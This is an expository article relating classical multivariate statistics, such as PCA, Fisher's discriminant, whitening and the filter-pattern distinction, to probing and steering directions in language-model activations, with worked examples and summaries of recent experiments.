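# What classical multivariate statistics says about finding directions in neural network activations

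## Activations, directions and the covariance matrix

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally. In much of this research, people record a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and treat each recording as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. They then look for directions in that space along which a concept such as truth, sentiment or refusal to answer varies. Statisticians have worked on problems of this form since 1901, using data on bodies, flowers and mental tests. Their field, multivariate statistics, analyzes data with many measurements for each case. Its central object is the covariance matrix, which describes how those measurements vary together.

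### From inputs to a table

Most of the networks in question are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of d numbers, the activation vector h, at each layer and token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum, known as the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token, and each layer adds the outputs of an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

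In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, through three language models. For each review, they kept the activation vector at the last token, at a layer a little before the middle of the network. Each model's vectors form a table with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per dimension. Here n is 2,000 and d is several thousand, so the table has more columns than rows. Classical tables had more rows than columns. For example, the iris data that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, and that Mardia (2023) reanalyses in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, have 150 rows and 4 columns.

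### Why concepts might be directions

A single column of the table rarely matches a concept. No operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes, as Barez and colleagues explain, so information can lie along any line. The expectation that concepts lie along lines goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one fixed vector leads from male words to female ones. This regularity was inconsistent from the start. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

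The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts throughout a network correspond to directions in activation space. One argument for it is that reading a concept from a direction takes little computation. A layer multiplies its input activation vector by a weight matrix, which means taking the vector's dot product with each row, so the layer can read a concept that lies along a fixed direction in a single step. Lee and colleagues regard this explanation as largely speculative. Directions would also let one vector carry many concepts at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a picture of the Matterhorn produces an activation vector that extends far along separate directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

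The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute. Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my disc" from "your disc" with 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset whenever they claim linearity. That seems right, and it greatly narrows claims such as "truth is a direction".

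A probe is a direction w whose dot product with an activation vector h, wᵀh, is used as a score for whether a concept is present. Researchers fit w on labelled examples and often evaluate it on new ones by its AUROC. If we pick one text that has the concept and one that lacks it, both at random, the AUROC is the probability that the first gets the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

Researchers use a steering vector w to change the model's behaviour. They add it to each activation vector h while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + aw for some strength a, and check whether the output shifts towards the concept. Lee and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but showing that the network uses the concept requires an intervention such as steering.

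A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. It rebuilds each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights form that vector's code, z. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the squared error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the total size of z, where the columns of D are the features. People then look at the inputs on which a feature has a large weight and guess what it stands for. The best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising the feature's weight made the model write about the bridge.

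### Mean, covariance and principal components

The mean μ of the table is its average row. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all rows h, and it has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column of the table, and the entry in row j and column k measures how much columns j and k rise and fall together.

Σ determines the variance along any direction. A unit vector v gives each input the score vᵀh. These scores have mean vᵀμ, and their variance, the average of (vᵀh − vᵀμ)², equals vᵀΣv. For example, suppose a table has two columns, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The variance is 5 along either axis, (5 + 4 + 4 + 5)/2 = 9 along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, and 1 along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2.

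The two diagonals are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that Σ scales without turning. They satisfy Σv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. Every covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If a unit vector u has components c₁, …, c_d along them, the variance along u is λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d². The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest, which makes the top eigenvector the direction of greatest variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors and ranks them by eigenvalue.

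Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit*, found the same direction by looking for the line with the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances to the points. By Pythagoras, for any line through the mean, a point's squared distance from the mean is its squared distance along the line plus its squared distance from the line. The distance from the mean doesn't depend on the line, so the line closest to the points is also the one along which they vary most.

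Whitening removes the differences in variance. It replaces h by Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), which divides the centered activation's component along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Afterwards the covariance matrix is the identity and every direction has variance 1. Whitening also changes angles. In the two-column example, the coordinate axes start at right angles, and after whitening the angle between them is about 143 degrees. So whether two concept directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates used to measure the angle. The formula works only if all d eigenvalues are above zero, and a table of n rows has at most n − 1 such eigenvalues, so it fails without modification when n is no larger than d.

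### Variation within and between classes

Labels add structure. Suppose a share π of the inputs is positive and the rest negative, with class means μ₁ and μ₀ and mean difference Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Each input's deviation from the overall mean has two parts, its deviation from its own class mean and the deviation of that class mean from μ. When one multiplies out and averages, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class. The positive class mean lies (1 − π)Δμ from μ and the negative one −πΔμ, which leaves

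Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ.

The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size. The other term, the between-class part, adds variance only along Δμ. The total variance along any direction v is therefore vᵀΣ_Wv + π(1 − π)(vᵀΔμ)².

An example shows why it matters to separate within-class from between-class variance. Suppose reviews have within-class variance 9 along a topic axis and 1 along a sentiment axis. Positive and negative reviews are equally common and have the same average topic, but their means lie 4 apart on sentiment. Total variance is then 9 along topic and 1 + 16/4 = 5 along sentiment. PCA, which uses no labels, returns the topic axis first, where the AUROC for sentiment is 0.5. The sentiment axis would reach 0.998 with normally distributed scores. Fisher's discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, is the classical way to account for nuisance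 variation, which here is topic.

### The classical methods and their modern uses

Each of the old methods served a practical purpose. Pearson wrote for physicists and biologists whose variables all contained error, and gave them a line that treats every variable alike. The psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), correlated tests of sensory discrimination with gradings of intelligence to estimate what they had in common. Harold Hotelling introduced PCA in 1933 to make sense of large numbers of correlated measurements, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling, Harold*. Thurstone, in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), wanted to classify temperaments and isolate separate mental abilities. He used factor analysis, which models many test scores as weighted sums of a few unobserved factors plus noise. Fisher asked in 1936 which weighted sum of four iris measurements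 best separates two species relative to the spread within them. His *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938) credits three papers from 1935 and 1936, one of them his own, with showing that such a sum can separate any chosen classes, such as the two sexes, or plants with more and less desirable progeny. Hotelling, in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936), used canonical correlation to compare two sets of measurements on the same people, such as mental tests and bodily dimensions. Barez and colleagues note that Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small language network in 1991.

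| Classical method | Original question | Use on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | Which weighted sum of measurements best separates two groups? | Probes, and their comparison with mean-difference steering vectors |
| Principal component analysis | Along which line do the points vary most? | Directions from pairs of contrasting texts; contrastive PCA, which uses a background dataset to remove topic and style |
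| Whitening | In which coordinates do all directions vary equally? | Concept vectors whose angles researchers want to compare |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Which scores on two sets of measurements correlate most? | Comparing two networks, or two layers |
| Factor analysis | Which few hidden quantities explain the correlations among many tests? | Sparse autoencoders |

The match is loosest in the last row. Factor analysis uses fewer factors than measured variables, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than dimensions and relies on only a few of them being active for each input.

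### Three questions for any direction

For a direction found by any method, we can ask whether it is stable in a new sample, whether it is mixed with something else, and whether another direction could fit equally well.

The stability of a mean-difference direction depends partly on the sample size and the number of dimensions. A mean difference computed from a sample equals the true Δμ plus noise. With n inputs split evenly between two classes, d dimensions, and an average within-class variance of τ per dimension, the noise has an expected squared length of 4dτ/n. If d is 4,000, n is 100, and the class means lie 4 within-class standard deviations apart, the true difference has a squared length of 16τ and the noise an expected 160τ. If the variance is also about equal in all dimensions, two independent samples give mean differences with a cosine of roughly 16/176, or 0.09, so the two directions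 are nearly unrelated even though they represent the same concept. With n at 10,000, the cosine rises to 0.91. Spearman already asked for at least two independent sets of measurements of each quantity, so that he could estimate the error before interpreting a correlation.

More data will not separate a concept from its companions. If the positive reviews in a dataset are also more often about restaurants, Δμ contains a restaurant component at any n. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives this warning for steering: even when a concept does have a direction, the one that researchers recover from contrasting examples may contain other factors that occur alongside it. Spearman had a correction for the case of a known third variable v:

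r = (r_pq − r_pv r_qv) / √((1 − r_pv²)(1 − r_qv²)).

If two variables p and q correlate at 0.5 and each correlates at 0.7 with a third variable v, the partial correlation between p and q controlling for v is about 0.02. But calculating it requires measurements of v, and nobody has a full list of what varies in a network's activations.

Pearson noted in 1901 that more than one line or plane may fit a cloud of points equally well. If the cloud is equally wide along its longest axes, no single line is best, and if it is a sphere, every plane through the centre fits equally well. Factor analysis always has more than one equally good solution, because rotated factors fit the covariance just as closely. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about steering, that more than one direction may switch a model's refusals on and off.

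The number of rivals also depends on which descriptions of a network count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in which descriptions they count as the same. Hotelling studied only those relations between two sets of measurements that stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates within each set. Principal components lack this invariance. Multiplying the first column of the two-column example by ten moves the top direction from 45 degrees to within five degrees of the first axis.

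## Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference as probe and steering vector

In 1936, Fisher asked which weighted sum of measurements best separates two groups. Applied to activations, the answer is a probe. The usual steering vector is the mean difference Δμ, which ignores the spread within each class. Researchers often use one direction for both probing and steering, although in language models the angle between a good probe and the mean difference can exceed 60 degrees.

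### Deriving the discriminant

The scores wᵀh have between-class variance π(1 − π)(wᵀΔμ)² and within-class variance wᵀΣ_Ww. The class share π doesn't depend on w, so the best direction maximises

J(w) = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_Ww).

At the maximum the gradient is zero. The gradient of the numerator is 2(wᵀΔμ)Δμ and that of the denominator is 2Σ_Ww, so the quotient rule leaves

(wᵀΣ_Ww) Δμ = (wᵀΔμ) Σ_Ww.

Both brackets are single numbers, so Σ_W w is parallel to Δμ, and w is parallel to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, the Fisher discriminant. The length of w is arbitrary because doubling it leaves J unchanged.

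The square root of J is the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, a random positive score minus a random negative one has mean wᵀΔμ and variance 2wᵀΣ_Ww. The AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which is Φ(√(J/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the activation vectors are also normal with a shared covariance, no score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC than the linear score that maximizes J.

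Unlike principal components, the discriminant also gives the same scores after any invertible linear change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix M maps each activation h to Mh, the mean difference becomes MΔμ and the discriminant becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which gives every activation the same score as before. When the mean difference is used as the probe, the scores can change, and so can their AUROC.

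### A coordinate that gets weight without differing

Take a table with two columns, each with within-class variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them:

Σ_W = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Δμ = (1, 0).

The classes differ by one standard deviation on the first column and not at all on the second. The mean difference, used as a probe, scores each input by its first column and has an AUROC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

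The inverse of Σ_W is [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]/0.19, so the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). Its score is the first column minus 0.9 times the second. The class means are still 1 apart on this score, but the within-class variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The means are therefore 2.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.95.

The second column has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself, yet it gets nearly as much weight as the first because it predicts the noise in the first. If the first column mixes sentiment with topic and the second contains only topic, subtracting the second removes most of the topic from the first. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. Anyone who used the probe's weights to locate sentiment in the network would wrongly place almost half of it in the second column.

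### Filters and patterns

This problem came up in neuroimaging before it came up in interpretability. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes, or many small volumes of brain tissue, and then display the weights as a picture of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on such a picture might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the channel with no brain signal gets as large a weight as the one that has it.

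A suppressor's weight can even be larger than the signal channel's and have the same sign. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so channel two gets twice the weight of channel one although its mean is the same in both classes. Including it raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83, for channel one alone, to 0.92.

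Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data. They call its counterpart a pattern: a vector a that describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. One can compute the pattern from the filter. Centre the data, write s = wᵀh for the score, and look for a vector a such that

h = a s + noise,

where the noise is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives Σw = a · var(s), so the pattern is Σw divided by the variance of the score. Haufe and colleagues prove a version for several filters at once and show that the answer is unique.

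In the two-column example, multiplying (1, −0.9) by Σ_W gives (0.19, 0), which lies along Δμ. The suppressor has dropped out. This holds for every Fisher discriminant, because Σ_W times Σ_W⁻¹Δμ is Δμ. Using the total covariance Σ changes only the length:

Σ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

The mean difference is thus the pattern that belongs to the Fisher filter. A poorer filter has a different pattern, and Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern is only as correct as the filter it comes from. For example, if the mean difference (1, 0) is itself the probe and the classes are equally common, its pattern is proportional to (1.25, 0.9), which includes the second column again.

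This correction soon became standard in neuroscience. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) included it in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, a tutorial on decoding brain recordings over time.

### The mass-mean probe and the regularised family

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied the same pair of directions to language models and called the method mass-mean probing. They compute the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. To classify new statements of the same kind, they multiply this difference by the inverse within-class covariance, which makes the probe a Fisher discriminant. To intervene on the model, they use the mean difference alone. In their comparison, as in several others, the mean difference steered better than a trained probe.

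Such comparisons test two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker test a whole path between them:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Along an eigenvector of Σ_W with eigenvalue e, this formula divides the component of Δμ by e + λ. When λ is tiny, components along high-variance directions shrink far more than those along low-variance ones, as in Fisher's formula. All components shrink about equally when λ is huge, so w_λ points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. In the two-column example, w_λ changes with λ as follows.

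| λ | Direction | AUROC | Angle from Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 42° |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 24° |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 5° |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0° |

The family is a form of regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman published in 1989. Friedman's method replaces the estimated covariance by a blend,

(1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI,

where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Setting γ = λ/(λ + τ) makes this blend proportional to Σ_W + λI, so both give the same direction. At λ = τ the estimated covariance and the featureless one get equal weight. Sadeghi and Becker need some such blend, because with fewer examples than dimensions their Σ_W has no inverse. They cite Friedman for the family and Haufe and colleagues for the filter-pattern identity, so this is a case of knowing borrowing. They use Fisher's name but don't cite Fisher's paper.

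### Probing and steering along the same path

The experiment covers three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two main concepts, sentiment and truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker use the Yelp reviews for sentiment. For truthfulness, they use the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. They estimate Δμ and Σ_W on about half of each dataset and evaluate 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference, on the rest.

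Probing performance is the AUROC on held-out texts. For truthfulness, steering performance is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt is the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and steering performance is the shift in log-odds from eight negative words to eight positive ones.

A fair comparison must also account for steering strength. Stronger steering usually has a bigger effect on the concept, but it also disrupts everything else more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore record the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences with and without steering. They measure the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then compare all directions at strengths that produce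 the same small side effect.

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. The mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60–0.89. Steering worked best at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ.

| Concept and model | Best probing λ | Best steering λ | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of chosen λ | Same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
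| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The last three columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "chosen λ" steered best on one held-out half of the data. Its effect is measured on the other half, so that choosing a λ that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result.

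For truthfulness, the best probe is a poor steering vector, and no direction clearly beats the mean difference. For sentiment, intermediate directions beat it by 27–56%, but this gain is fragile. The sentiment probe was trained on whole reviews, while steering acted on short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The ratio of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma also overstates the gain, because changing the prompts cut its denominator, the effect of the mean difference, to a third.

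The gap between the best probe and the best steering vector is more robust. A sweep over ten layers per model found it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so these results are closer to six cases tested at ten depths than to 60 independent tests. The gap also appeared when Sadeghi and Becker rotated activation vectors towards the direction instead of adding the direction to them, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

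Gemma's mean difference barely works as a probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it steers truthfulness about as strongly as Qwen's does. Sampling error may partly explain the weak probe. When the classes are equal in size, the error in the estimated mean difference has covariance 4Σ_W/n, so it is largest along the directions that vary most within classes. A probe that puts weight on those directions picks up their within-class variation. A real difference between the classes along the same directions would also weaken the probe, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

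The results are less clear for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, sampled six answers to each, and computed a direction for "unknown" from the questions that got no correct answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers had varied, steering along the mean difference raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, but it added only 2–5 points where a model had kept repeating the same wrong answer. The best probe raised abstention less than the mean difference did in LLaMA (32 points against 44) and by about the same amount in Qwen and Gemma.

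### Carrying directions between models

Probes and steering vectors also transfer between models by different rules. Suppose a matrix M and an offset b approximately convert model A's activations into model B's, so that h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so adding it to h_A moves the converted vector by Mδ, and the offset cancels. A probe w turns an activation vector into a score, so it needs a map in the other direction. If h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, then wᵀh_A ≈ (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B plus a constant, and the probe for model B is Nᵀw. The mean difference and the discriminant, respectively, follow these same two rules under a change of coordinates.

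Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 neutral texts and transferred directions between all pairs of models. Probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Probes transferred into Gemma with the rule for displacements, which is the wrong rule for probes, fell almost to chance.

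The evidence that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it is modest. AUROC levels off near 1, which makes the probes look better than they are. When separation is measured in standard deviations, the probes kept only 65–79% of it, and the count falls to 9 of 12. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

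### How far apart the two directions can be

At λ = τ, the cosine between probe and mean difference in these models was 0.25–0.46, an angle of 63 to 75 degrees. In principle, the angle can be almost 90 degrees. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) assume that an activation vector is a sum z₁a₁ + … + z_ma_m, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text and aᵢ is its representation vector. Only a few strengths are nonzero for any one text. A probe vector bᵢ recovers zᵢ if bᵢᵀaᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢᵀaⱼ is close to 0 for every other concept j. These conditions don't require aᵢ and bᵢ to be parallel.

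To build an extreme case, take many unit vectors c₁, …, c_m that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and two more, p and q, nearly perpendicular to all of them. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + tp and bᵢ = cᵢ + tq.

The products bᵢᵀaⱼ have the required values because p and q contribute almost nothing to them. But the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1/(1 + t²), which for t = 3 is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Each concept still has an accurate probe, even though the representation vectors of different concepts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other.

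Part of this gap comes from the tq term in each probe, which adds length but barely affects the probe's output because the activations hardly vary along q. Without it, the cosine rises to 0.32. The rest comes from the suppressor effect again, since every concept pushes activations along p and a probe for any one of them must ignore p. Garg and colleagues also prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than g, and the probes' error is at most ε, the cosine between a concept's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/g². With unit vectors and small errors, the two directions must therefore nearly coincide. The theorem establishes what is possible, but trained networks may do nothing so extreme.

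Under the same assumption, the mean difference Δμ equals the sum of all the representation vectors, each multiplied by the difference in its concept's average strength between the classes. If only concept i differs, Δμ lies along aᵢ. If another concept also differs, such as restaurants in the earlier example, it adds its own vector. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹ won't remove that vector, because it corrects only for variation within the classes.

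### What the separation of the classes predicts about steering

When the mean difference is used as the steering vector, the shape of the two classes might predict how well it works. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They recorded activations for each question with the answer that matched the behaviour or trait and with the opposite answer, and used the average difference as the steering vector. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

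Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where two measurements on the training data were high. The first is the cosine between each question's activation difference and the average difference. The second is the separation of the two classes along the mean-difference line in standard deviations, the same √J as above. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the failures, because vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 training questions had cosines above 0.99 with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same model and datasets, attributes the failures to behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one straight line. That is plausible, but the differences could also be scattered because much else changes with the answer, even if the concept has a direction.

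In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness steers well even though it separates the classes by only about a third of a standard deviation, which is a reason not to use separation as a general test of steering. Braun and colleagues compare datasets within one model, so their rule may not extend to comparisons between models.

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, rate steering directions by Δμᵀ(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, a regularised version of Fisher's maximum. They argue that the mean difference equals the discriminant when within-class variance is the same in all directions, and stays close to it if the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the regularised covariance is bounded. The bound has to be tight, because the cosine between the two directions can be as low as 0.44 at a ratio of 19, as in the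 two-column example without regularisation, and 0.06 at a ratio of 1,000. The measured cosines of 0.25–0.46 suggest that the within-class variance of activations is far from equal in all directions. The score measures how well a probe could separate the classes, but Sadeghi and Becker's results show that good separation and strong steering do not always go together.

### Is the mean difference the causal direction?

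The identity Σ_WΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = Δμ doesn't show that moving activations along the mean difference is the right way to change a concept, even if we interpret the discriminant as a way to read the concept and the mean difference as the concept itself. The identity is algebra and holds for any labels, including random ones. It doesn't describe how the network uses the activations afterwards.

Two hypothetical networks could both produce the two-column table above, with the same Δμ and Σ_W, but use the columns differently. In network A, later layers compute the first column minus 0.9 times the second and write more positively when the result is high. In network B, they use the first column alone. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises the quantity that later layers use by 1 in both networks. A push of length 1 along the discriminant raises it by 1.35 in A and by 0.74 in B. The discriminant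 is therefore a better steering vector than the mean difference in A but not in B, and no statistic computed from the table can distinguish the two networks.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the size of a push. Suppose we measure it as distance after whitening with Σ_W, so that a push counts as larger in directions where activations vary little. The best push for a network that reads along r is then Σ_Wr. For network A this is the mean difference, but it beats the discriminant by only about 2%. The mean difference is thus the best steering vector if the network reads the concept with Fisher's discriminant and if the right measure of a push's size is how unusual it makes the activations. Both conditions need to be tested on the network. Kiho Park and colleagues' causal inner product also links probing and steering by changing how one measures lengths and angles.

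*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain recording from those in which a response comes after it. In the first kind, if experimenters assign the stimulus at random, any channel whose average activity differs between conditions is an effect of the stimulus. Classifier weights don't support this inference. If the stimulus and an unrelated process in channel 2 both affect channel 1, channel 2 gets weight as a suppressor even though the stimulus doesn't affect it. If the stimulus affects channel 1, which in turn affects channel 2, then channel 2 is an effect but gets no weight, because it adds no information about the stimulus beyond what channel 1 provides.

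In this scheme, a mean difference between positive and negative texts describes the texts' effect on the activations. This interpretation requires that the two sets of texts differ in nothing else on average, and sentiment was not randomly assigned to Yelp reviewers. Steering concerns a different effect, that of the activations on the output. The direction for "unknown" is weaker still as causal evidence, because its labels come from the model's own answers, which come after the activations. According to Weichwald and colleagues, only class averages in the stimulus-first design support an unambiguous causal interpretation on their own.

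Sadeghi and Becker have the best evidence for using the mean difference for steering. They assumed that only the part of a push along Δμ has any effect, and predicted the whole steering curve from just the angle between w_λ and Δμ and the strength at which w_λ reaches the permitted side effect. The predicted curves had correlations of 0.91–1.00 with the measured ones, and for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen they were close to the measured values at most points. In those two cases the models behave much like network B.

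The assumption fails for sentiment. At λ = 100τ it predicts effects 1.12 and 1.19 times that of the mean difference in LLaMA and Qwen, but the measured values were 1.29 and 1.51, so components perpendicular to Δμ also steer. The fit is worst in Gemma, where the sentiment vectors carried over from the other two models produce 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference, despite having cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with it. Sadeghi and Becker suspect that most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. If so, the mean difference steers because of a small useful part that other vectors share.

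## Probes fitted with fewer examples than dimensions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer, they averaged the activation vectors over each sentence and computed principal components. Some components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the usual 0.05 significance level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis still found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

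The correlations in the random network are consistent with noise. At a threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty is significant even when there is no real correlation, so testing 50 components in each of 12 layers would produce about 30 false positives. Standard corrections for multiple tests remove them. The probe's accuracy is probably real, because even a random network gives each word its own fixed vector. The average over a sentence therefore approximates a word count, and a probe can use it to detect words in the input such as "terrible" or "wonderful" without the network having learned anything about sentiment.

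To measure what training adds, the researchers also fitted probes to 100 copies of the network with different random weights. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. This is weak evidence that BERT learns nothing about sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random networks grew in later layers and counting words already predicts sentiment well. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

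A third test probed Pythia-160m, another small language model, for the coordinates of places. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. Trained layers did better than random ones, and at the last layer the difference was about 25 times the spread among random networks. Training thus improved the probe's results in two of the three tasks, but by less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

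### Perfect separation of random labels

A linear probe can easily fit noise when it has few training examples. A probe on d-dimensional activations has d + 1 adjustable numbers, including its threshold, and giving n training examples scores of exactly +1 or −1 means solving n linear equations. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for every labelling. BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so a probe can separate 300 sentences perfectly even if their labels are random.

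Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out what happens with more points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for hyperplanes through the origin. Let C(n, d) be the number of labellings of n points that such a hyperplane can separate, and add one more point. If a hyperplane that separates the old points passes through the new one, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so exactly C(n, d − 1) labellings count twice:

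C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

Repeating this step gives C(n, d) = 2 × the sum of the binomial coefficients (n − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1. A threshold acts as one extra dimension, so a probe with a threshold can separate a share of the 2ⁿ labellings equal to the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. For four points in a plane, this share is 7/8.

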